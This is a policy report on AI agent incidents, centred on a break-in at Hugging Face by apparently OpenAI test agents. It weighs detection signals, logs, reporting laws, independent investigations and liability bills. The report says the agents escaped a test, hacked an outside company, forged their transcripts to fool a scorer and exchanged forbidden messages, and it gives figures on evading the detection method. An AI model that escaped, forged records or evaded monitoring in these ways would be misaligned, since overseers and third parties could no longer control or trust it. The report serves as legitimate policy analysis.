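| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found after rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
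|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The false-match rate, in the last column, matters most in practice. If 10,000 conversations are active in the time span, a rate of 1.5% produces about 150 innocent matches alongside the right one. For web pages, the number would be more than 1,000. A stricter test requiring six of nine traits cut the rate for conversations to 0.2%, or about 20 innocent matches, but missed a fifth of the marked conversations.

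The authorised body could repeat the test with a new combination and keep only the accounts that match twice. If the errors were independent, a search of 10,000 conversations would then produce a false match only about once in 25 attempts, but it would find the right account just 62% of the time. The errors probably aren't independent, though, because a long and varied conversation is likely to match many combinations.

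Evading detection makes the agent less effective. With nine traits per conversation, targeted rewriting reduced detection only from 100% to 85%, while doubling the length of the messages and losing 28% of the names in them. In the hacking exercises, with six traits, rewriting cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17%. An operator could also make the agent ignore any message that contains enough of the listed traits, but in the researchers' strictest tests this would have discarded 84% of ordinary conversations, which would ruin most scams.

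These results come from small models and artificial conversations. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the traits easier to find. The false-match rate for hacking is based on only 150 sessions.

The computing a search needs depends on how many sessions are active at the time, not on the size of the vendor's whole archive. In tests with 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, the time for an exact text search rose in proportion to the number of sessions. That is encouraging, but a big vendor may have far more sessions to search, and searching for traits takes more computing than searching for exact text because a classifier has to score each session.

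### What an account doesn't reveal

The protocol can't trace an agent whose model runs on the operator's own machines, because no vendor has a record of it. Hugging Face analysed the attack with a freely available model on its own servers, and an attacker could also run that model privately. Chocron and colleagues argue that most capable agents still depend on vendors, including those in the Mexican break-ins and the espionage campaign that Anthropic stopped. But if the protocol became common, criminals would have a stronger reason to accept a weaker model that leaves no vendor records.

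The owner of an account may also not be the person who used it to cause harm. The criminal who hijacked an AI company's test system used the company's access keys for further attacks. Tracing those keys would have led to the company, which could then have cancelled them, but an investigator who stopped there would have blamed the victim.

Privacy also limits the method. Some business customers have agreements that the vendor won't keep their requests, so there would be nothing to search. For everyone else, the vendor does the search internally, and the authorised body doesn't see unrelated conversations. But the vendor's staff would probably have to read some people's private sessions to rule out false matches.

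A government could use the same tool to find its critics by planting a phrase on a website that dissidents read and asking vendors whose agents had picked it up. Chocron and colleagues want vendors to accept requests only from authorised bodies, keep a record of each request, and review matches before acting on them. Those safeguards are sensible, but a vendor with customers in many countries would still have to decide which governments count as authorised.

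### Identifiers and logs

An agent could instead identify its owner to the services it uses. It would do this with a label called an agent identifier, preferably with a digital signature that others can't copy. The internet company Cloudflare promotes one such system for websites, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025. An identifier works immediately and doesn't require anyone to search private conversations. But it works only if operators use it, and those with something to hide won't. Even a legitimate company may decline, as Perplexity did when Amazon wanted its shopping assistant's traffic labeled.

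Activity logs record each step an agent took. They are the best evidence of how an accident happened, but few of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey kept them.

| Method | What it can prove | What it can't prove | Who must adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Which registered operator's agent made a request | Whether an outsider had hijacked the agent | Operators, the services that agents visit, and a body that checks identities |
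| Activity log | What the agent did and in what order | Who owns the agent, if a victim finds the log | Whoever runs the agent |
| Planted signal | Which account was using the model when it read the signal | Who controlled the account | Vendors and an authorised body |

A log is only reliable if the agent can't change it. Agents in the Hugging Face attack forged parts of their transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found that most transcripts were also missing some activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had restarted. To measure the gaps, they picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that they had slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board. They could check this because the message board and the transcripts were separate records. An operator with a single log that the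 agent can edit would have nothing to compare it with.

### Which incidents companies must report

The law can also require companies to come forward. The main AI-specific duties in the EU and California are:

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's developer | National authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Postponed in practice |
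| EU AI Act, most powerful general models | The model's developer | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |

The EU's reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, such as AI that helps run power grids or decides who gets public benefits. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the rules for these systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, so the duty has little effect for now. Other EU laws, including those on medical devices and network security, already require some reports.

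A voluntary code of practice makes the EU deadline more specific for the most powerful general models. Developers that follow it send a first report within two days if a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten for a death and within 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

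SB 53 covers fewer events. Developers must report deaths or injuries that result from loss of control of a model, or from tampering with or theft of the model itself. They must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", for which the law sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, they must report when a model deceives them to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

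The Hugging Face break-in may not have met either standard. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but they meant their forged records for a scoring program, not for the company's staff. The EU's duty applies to models on the market, and an unreleased research model carried out most of the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was on the market, so the EU rules may have applied to its share. OpenAI went public the day after it made the connection, sooner than any of these rules would have required for a breach of this kind.

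Even a prompt report might not have helped Hugging Face, because these rules require reports to go to public authorities and give victims no right to see them. California also exempts the reports from its public records law, and its first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

A bill in the US Congress would leave a similar gap. Two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the break-in as an example. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that developers would have to report only a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage, and only if they happened outside structured testing. The break-in might therefore be exempt, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test.

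### What incident databases can count

Public databases collect known incidents. They are useful for showing that a kind of failure is possible and for finding earlier examples of it, but they can't show how often it happens because nobody records how many agents ran without trouble. If a database lists 50 incidents one year and 100 the next, while the use of agents triples, the recorded rate per agent has fallen by a third. The real rate could still have risen if companies disclosed a smaller share of their failures in the second year.

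The totals also depend on what counts as one incident. Michigan's fraud program wrongly accused about 20,000 people, and a database could list that as a single entry, the same as a driverless car scraping a bumper. The Hugging Face attack could be one incident or 700, depending on whether the database counts victims or agents.

The larger problem is incidents that companies never disclose. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for the report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates each incident on two scales: how far the agent knowingly went beyond its limits, and what it did to avoid detection. The scales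 make the cases easier to compare, but the 44 cases include only what the four companies recorded and shared.

*Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that the public knows about OpenAI's internal failures only because its agents attacked an outside company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's own timeline supports this. Its agents had been exchanging forbidden messages since May, but the company disclosed that only after the attack.

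### Six days at OpenAI

After a serious incident, the company that caused it usually has the best evidence and the strongest reason to present it favourably. OpenAI let outsiders from METR and Redwood Research examine the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and published their findings on 26 August.

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. For the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI added transcripts of every agent it could find that had interacted with the main message board, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

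The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July and seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what they did and why. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of the company's safeguards and response. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the terms. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes this. One passage it removed was about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of computing for their analysis.

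METR had set out what a full investigation would need on 28 July, one day before the agreement, according to a list of posts by METR. The Decoder reports that it wanted companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The access OpenAI gave was much narrower than METR's proposal:

| What METR proposed | What the investigators got |
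|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model behind about 95% of the attack |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed questions |
| An answer on whether the company's fixes would work | Outside the agreed questions |

OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from accessing the main model. That was a reasonable precaution, but it meant nobody outside the company could test whether the model would repeat the behavior or do something worse.

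### Whether investigators need legal powers

Two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, want Congress to create a federal body modelled on the NTSB, which investigated the Uber crash in Arizona. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate an incident like this one, and that everyone known to have examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. The new body could demand documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect companies, it could investigate only after specified events, would have to limit its investigation to the incident, and would keep certain information confidential.

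Congress already has some of these powers, and senators from both parties have questioned OpenAI. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked the company in September whether it had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood. Senator Josh Hawley sent it 16 questions as part of a planned subcommittee investigation, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A committee can compel people to testify, but it has no standing team of engineers to interpret 70,000 messages between agents.

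The best argument for voluntary access is speed. Wijk and colleagues arrived while OpenAI was still working out what had happened, talked to researchers who were willing to help, and published within a month. The NTSB took about 20 months to publish its account of the Uber crash. AI developers replace their models so often that a report that took that long might describe a system no longer in use.

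A company that admits investigators voluntarily can also refuse them, or offer narrower terms next time, and the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. Investigators who hope to be invited back may be too lenient without meaning to be. A law could avoid some of these problems without giving up speed by requiring companies to preserve their records and admit outside researchers early, while a public body carries out the slower inquiry.

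Such a body might not settle who should pay. US law keeps the NTSB's reports, including its conclusions about cause, out of lawsuits for damages so that investigations focus on preventing accidents. Lawyers can still use the facts its investigators collect. Under the same rule, a company in Hugging Face's position could learn what an agent had done and whose it was, but it would have to persuade a court that the operator was careless without using the body's conclusions.

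## Proposed rules for developers and operators

Investigators may establish what an agent did and still find nobody who clearly deserves the blame. People usually hold someone responsible for harm only if that person could have prevented it and knew, or should have known, that it might happen. By the time an agent causes harm, its developer may no longer control it, and its operator may not have known that it could behave that way.

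### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem the "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer is responsible for defects and the operator for misuse. Matthias argued that this arrangement fails for machines that learn. He gave the example of a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in a building and one day leaves an executive waiting so long that he misses an important meeting. The programmers did not write the rule it followed, the building's managers could not have predicted it, and no part was broken. Matthias concluded that society had to either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody could fairly be blamed for some of the harm they do.

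An AI agent usually involves several companies, each of which sees only part of the system. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out that some risks appear only when someone combines the parts, so no company could have found them alone. The legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor argued in 2025 that accountability makes sense only if one party has both knowledge and control at the same time. Reed and colleagues would keep the business that uses the agent mainly responsible, but extend duties to its suppliers according to what each one knew and could have prevented.

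One reply is that whoever releases a program has already chosen the risk. A delivery firm with 10,000 vans can't say which will crash, but it knows that some will and sends them out anyway. Reed and colleagues object that people are not legally liable for every failure of a tool or human agent they chose. They are usually liable only if they could have foreseen the failure and did not take suitable precautions. That is true of negligence, but legislators can choose strict liability instead, which makes a company pay without implying that it did anything wrong. The responsibility gap is therefore a better argument against sending executives to prison than against making their companies pay damages.

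In the best-documented case, there was hardly any gap, because OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June 2026 that agents were breaking the limits of a test and could have stopped it. Companies will also find it harder to claim ignorance from now on. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) quotes the lawyer Elimu Kajunju, who argues that only the first company whose agents hacked an outsider could say it had not known this might happen. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI has since notified dozens of third parties about its agents' activities.

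### How liability changes what companies do

Economists care more about which rule leads companies to behave sensibly than about who deserves the blame. A company decides both how careful to be and how much of a risky activity to carry out.

Suppose each job an agent does earns its operator $4 and causes an average of $10 of harm to strangers. Checking the job costs $1 and cuts the average harm to $5. Under a negligence rule, the operator checks every job, because a careful operator owes nothing. It keeps $3 per job and continues, although strangers lose $5 each time. Under strict liability, the operator would also have to pay that $5 and would lose $2 per job, so it stops. Stopping is better because the harm is greater than the profit.

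But strict liability can also stop work that is worth doing. If the same job were a security test that saved other companies $10, society would gain $8. The operator would still lose $2 and stop, because it can't charge those companies for the benefit. People who give software away face the same problem.

Another approach is to put the cost on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, the "least-cost avoider". Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, argues that this is often the developer, which controls the design, the training data and the safety measures. But the cheapest way to protect PocketOS's database was to keep a backup somewhere else, which the model's developer could not have done.

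Haykel also suggests shifting the burden of proof. If a victim showed that an agent departed from good industry practice and that this caused the injury, the developer would be liable unless it could prove otherwise. This would help victims who can't inspect the program, but Haykel acknowledges that the industry has few agreed standards for judging an agent.

### Companies that can't afford the damage

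No liability rule works well if the company can't pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a program has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, an expected cost to society of $10 million. If the developer has only $100 million, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected cost is $1 million. It would not spend $3 million to remove the risk, although doing so would save society an expected $10 million.

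Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". Its behaviour depends on the liability rule in a surprising way. Suppose a cheaper safeguard costs $800,000 and halves the risk to 0.5%:

| Rule | Expected cost without safeguard | Expected cost with safeguard | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, developer can pay in full | $10 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, developer has $100 million | $1 million | $500,000 | No |
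| Negligence, developer has $100 million | $1 million | $0 | Yes |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance for $1 billion | $10 million | $5 million | Yes, if the insurer lowers the premium |

The costs exclude the price of the safeguard. Under strict liability, the safeguard saves the poorer developer only $500,000, which is less than it costs. Under negligence, it saves $1 million, because a careful developer owes nothing if an accident still happens. Negligence can therefore make a poor company more careful if courts can recognise good care, but the victims of a careful developer then get no compensation.

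Compulsory insurance gives developers a reason to be careful and compensates victims. It only works if the insurer can tell whether safeguards are in place. Without insurance, even a rich company could limit its losses by putting its riskiest agents in a small subsidiary, although courts sometimes make the parent company pay.

### Six proposals

The main proposals range from prison sentences to unenforceable promises:

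| Proposal | Who is bound | What triggers the duty | Who enforces it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of AI agents | Hacking by an agent, combined with poor safeguards or reckless use | Prosecutors and attorneys general | Not passed |
| AI LEAD Act | Mainly developers | Harm from a careless design, poor warnings, a broken promise or a defect | Attorneys general and individual victims | Not passed |
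| Insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act | Companies with the most dangerous systems | Running such a system | Probably a licensing body | An idea under discussion |
| EU AI Act's oversight duties | Developers and operators of high-risk systems | Selling or using such a system | National authorities | Law, but postponed to December 2027 or later |
| Five Eyes guidance | Nobody | Deciding to use AI agents | Nobody | Published in May 2026 |
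| White House accord | Six large companies | Training or deploying advanced models | The companies and auditors they hire | First deadline on 31 December |

Two earlier cases can serve as tests. The misfire is the break-in at Hugging Face. The abuse is the attack on the Monterrey water utility, changed so that the utility is in the United States and the attacker uses Claude to get past the login, then cuts off the water.

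### Making hacking by agents a crime

The main US hacking law is hard to apply to agents because prosecutors have to prove intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's incidents would make them "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt", according to Johnson.

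The next day, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk reports that developers who failed to put reasonable safeguards in place would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The bill would also cover operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly" causes hacking damage. Recklessness normally describes a person's state of mind, so a court might have to decide whether the word refers to the agent or the operator. Hawley's own outline, in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, is easier to apply because it concerns users who recklessly deploy agents.

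The bill's strongest point is that it targets people's decision to release or run a program they know can hack. Murphy wants executives to face prison, which can deter people whose company could easily afford a fine.

Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that even amending the hacking law might not help, because such laws are supposed to apply to any technology. Other Republicans on the subcommittee emphasised competition with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). An opinion piece, RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), compares the bill to making carmakers pay when robbers escape in one of their cars. The comparison works for abuse, but not for cases where a program causes harm without anyone directing it to.

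The bill could also discourage safety testing. A developer that tests its model for hacking skills creates evidence that it knew about them. The words "had reason to know" reduce this problem, since a developer could not protect itself by refusing to test. Security researchers would still need a clear exemption, because they often have to run models without filters. The Justice Department already has a policy, which Bailey helped develop, against prosecuting good-faith security research.

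Open models, which anyone can download and run, are another difficulty because users can remove their safeguards and the developer can't restore them. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that the security company Mindgard got the Chinese open model Kimi K3 to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The article also describes a letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open models because they strengthen defence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that they do, but Hugging Face's investigators needed an open model when commercial models refused to help them. If courts decided that no open model could have reasonable safeguards, the bill would effectively ban the capable ones.

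In the Hugging Face case, prosecutors would have a strong argument because OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it clearly knew that they could. OpenAI would reply that it had isolated the agents and that they escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. In the water case, the attacker is already guilty under current law. The bill would add Anthropic as a possible defendant, and a jury would have to decide whether its safeguards were reasonable even though a determined liar could get around them.

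Congress had not passed the bill by 9 November, according to Dickinson Wright, and no federal law specifically covers liability for AI agents. RedState thought the bill unlikely to advance so late in the current Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. If it has not passed by then, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Treating AI systems as products

Hawley had already introduced the AI LEAD Act with the Democrat Dick Durbin in September 2025. The *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) treats every AI system as a product. It defines AI so broadly that the definition would probably cover Knight Capital's router, which contained no AI in the usual sense.

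A developer would be liable for harm caused by careless design or warnings, or by a product that did not meet an explicit promise. It would also be strictly liable for a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer had taken all possible care. The bill addresses the responsibility gap most directly by including "unexpected skills or behaviors" in its definition of a product's design, so a developer would have trouble arguing that an agent's surprising actions had nothing to do with the design.

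Victims could claim for financial losses as well as injuries, although the law often bars claims for financial losses between strangers. Developers could not use contracts to limit their liability unreasonably. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the reach of US courts, the operator might have to pay instead.

That last rule protects victims when developers can't be made to pay damages, but it could be very hard on small firms. A clinic that uses a free model from a foreign developer might owe everything the developer would have owed. The clinic could then try to recover the money from the developer, but would get little if the developer were bankrupt. The bill's definition of a developer also includes people who give their models away, though they would not be strictly liable for harm caused only by someone else's substantial changes.

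If the developer is solvent and in court, the judge would have to dismiss the operator from the case unless the operator substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. An operator that carelessly gave a sound agent far too much access did neither, so it would be dismissed, and victims would have to rely on state negligence law.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* quotes supporters of the bill, including the American Association for Justice, which represents lawyers who bring such cases. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. Neither side has measured how many harms the bill would prevent or how many products it would keep off the market.

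The bill would have done little for Hugging Face. Although it refers to harm to businesses, it allows only individuals and groups of individuals to sue as private parties. Strict liability also depends on the product's condition when the developer sold or distributed it, but most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. In the water case, residents could sue Anthropic because it is foreseeable that criminals will misuse a capable model, but they would generally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The attacker would also be liable for causing the harm, if they could be found.

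This bill also lapses on 3 January unless Congress passes it first. Durbin is retiring from the Senate, so it would need a new Democratic sponsor.

A draft from Senator Warner's office (2026) would require agents to act with the care of a prudent person, follow the user's directions and keep records of what they do. It mainly protects users, so it would not help a stranger whose system an agent breaks into. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow down or shut off dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Such an order could limit the harm, but only if the government found out about it in time.

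### Insurance modelled on nuclear power

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private insurers would not cover the full cost of a nuclear accident. The operator of each large nuclear plant must now buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large U.S. reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. They owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining losses.

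A law could require developers of the most capable AI models to insure themselves and share the cost of a disaster caused by any one of them. Victims would have money to claim from, and each company would have a reason to watch its competitors' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear operators set up a joint body to inspect one another's plants.

But there are far fewer companies, and the six that signed the White House accord would each have to contribute about $2.7 billion to match the nuclear fund. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, describes an expert panel in October that also pointed to two problems insurers already have with agents: rapid change and shared weaknesses. Reactor accidents, by contrast, rarely coincide.

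A limit on liability is a hidden subsidy, because someone else bears the losses above it. Small developers might not find an insurer, so a duty to insure would need to apply only to models above a set level of danger. It is unclear who would pay the premium for an open model after thousands of people have downloaded it. Defensive researchers would need cheaper cover or an exemption.

Insurance would work reasonably well for the Hugging Face break-in. The damage was far below the nuclear limits, and under strict liability Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. An insurer that learned of the agents' forbidden messages in May might have demanded changes before July. In the water case, residents could receive compensation even if nobody caught the attacker. Developers would then pay for other people's crimes, which is hard to justify unless their models made those crimes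 much easier.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk systems before they cause harm. Developers must design them so that people can understand their limits, override their decisions and stop them. The design must also help people notice when they are trusting the system too much. Operators must monitor the system, generally keep its logs for at least six months, and assign trained people with the authority to step in. National authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

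These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The EU postponed them, along with the reporting duty for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The case for these rules is that preventing harm helps victims more than lawsuits do, especially when the harm can't be undone. Michigan's wrong fraud findings would have been much less likely if trained staff had been required to review them. The main objection is that people often can't supervise agents in detail, whatever the law requires. Chris Painter, the president of METR, made this point about supervision at the Senate hearing, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). A firm could also comply on paper by appointing a supervisor who approves everything.

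Small firms have to pay for documentation and training even if their system never causes harm. Open models are mostly exempt from the Act's rules for AI systems, but not when someone uses them in a high-risk system. The Act also exempts research and testing before a product's release, except for tests in real-world conditions.

That exemption would probably have covered the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, at least while OpenAI was only testing it. The oversight duties would not help against the water attacker, because a criminal would not assign anyone to supervise the system. Separate duties already in force are more relevant. They require developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks, including the risk that their models help with large cyberattacks.

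### Guidance for organisations that use agents

In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published joint guidance on AI agents. They advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks, give agents no more access than they need, monitor them, and keep people in charge of decisions with serious consequences.

The guidance is cheap to follow compared with a lawsuit, and it does not restrict open models or defensive research. It also addresses the careless operators whom the AI LEAD Act would mostly spare. Nobody can enforce it directly, but a court deciding whether an operator took reasonable care could consider whether the operator ignored well-known official advice. However, a small business without security staff may struggle to apply the guidance and could look careless compared with a bank.

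Tighter limits on what OpenAI's agents could reach might have kept them away from Hugging Face, though the guidance is mainly for organisations adopting agents rather than laboratories testing them. The attacker in the water utility case would ignore the guidance, but the utility could still benefit from the same basic precautions, such as separating its office network from its control systems.

### The White House accord

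On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary commitment on the safety of advanced models. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* describes four layers of checks:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
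2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies met administration officials on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

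The best argument for the accord is that the companies could begin within months while the bills were stuck in Congress. It also covers training and internal use, which product liability may miss. Krishnan reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that companies could stop being morally bound. One possible way to enforce it is that the FTC could treat a company's public claim to have an auditor as deceptive if the company doesn't have one.

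The audits may also be hard to compare. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. Each company could therefore choose an undemanding auditor or method. The signatories will meet regularly to develop standards, so small competitors could end up with rules written by their largest rivals. According to MeriTalk, Hawley told the Senate hearing that AI companies should not write the regulations. For now, the accord does not bind small firms, most open-model developers, or defensive researchers outside the signatory companies.

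The Hugging Face break-in fits the first layer almost exactly. But OpenAI already had an alert, and staff let the run continue. An internal team with the power to insist on repairs might have stopped it, while an outside auditor who visited every few months would probably have come too late. Hugging Face would get no compensation under the accord. In the water case, better monitoring might help Anthropic notice the attacker sooner, but the attacker could switch to a model from a company that has not signed the accord.

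The signatories acknowledged that turning these steps into law might make sense. One option is a safe harbour, which protects a company from some lawsuits if it accepts outside checks. Under SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, private organisations would certify developers, who could then use the certificate as a defence in claims for injury or property damage. Small firms might welcome the certainty if they could afford the audit.

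Haykel warns that certifiers who depend on developers for income may compete by being lenient, and that an audit can be out of date within weeks. The most reckless developers might not apply for certification. In February 2025, OpenAI's safeguards did not stop its agent Operator from spending $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission. If a certified agent made a much more expensive mistake that the safe harbour covered, the victim could lose the right to compensation because the developer had passed an audit.
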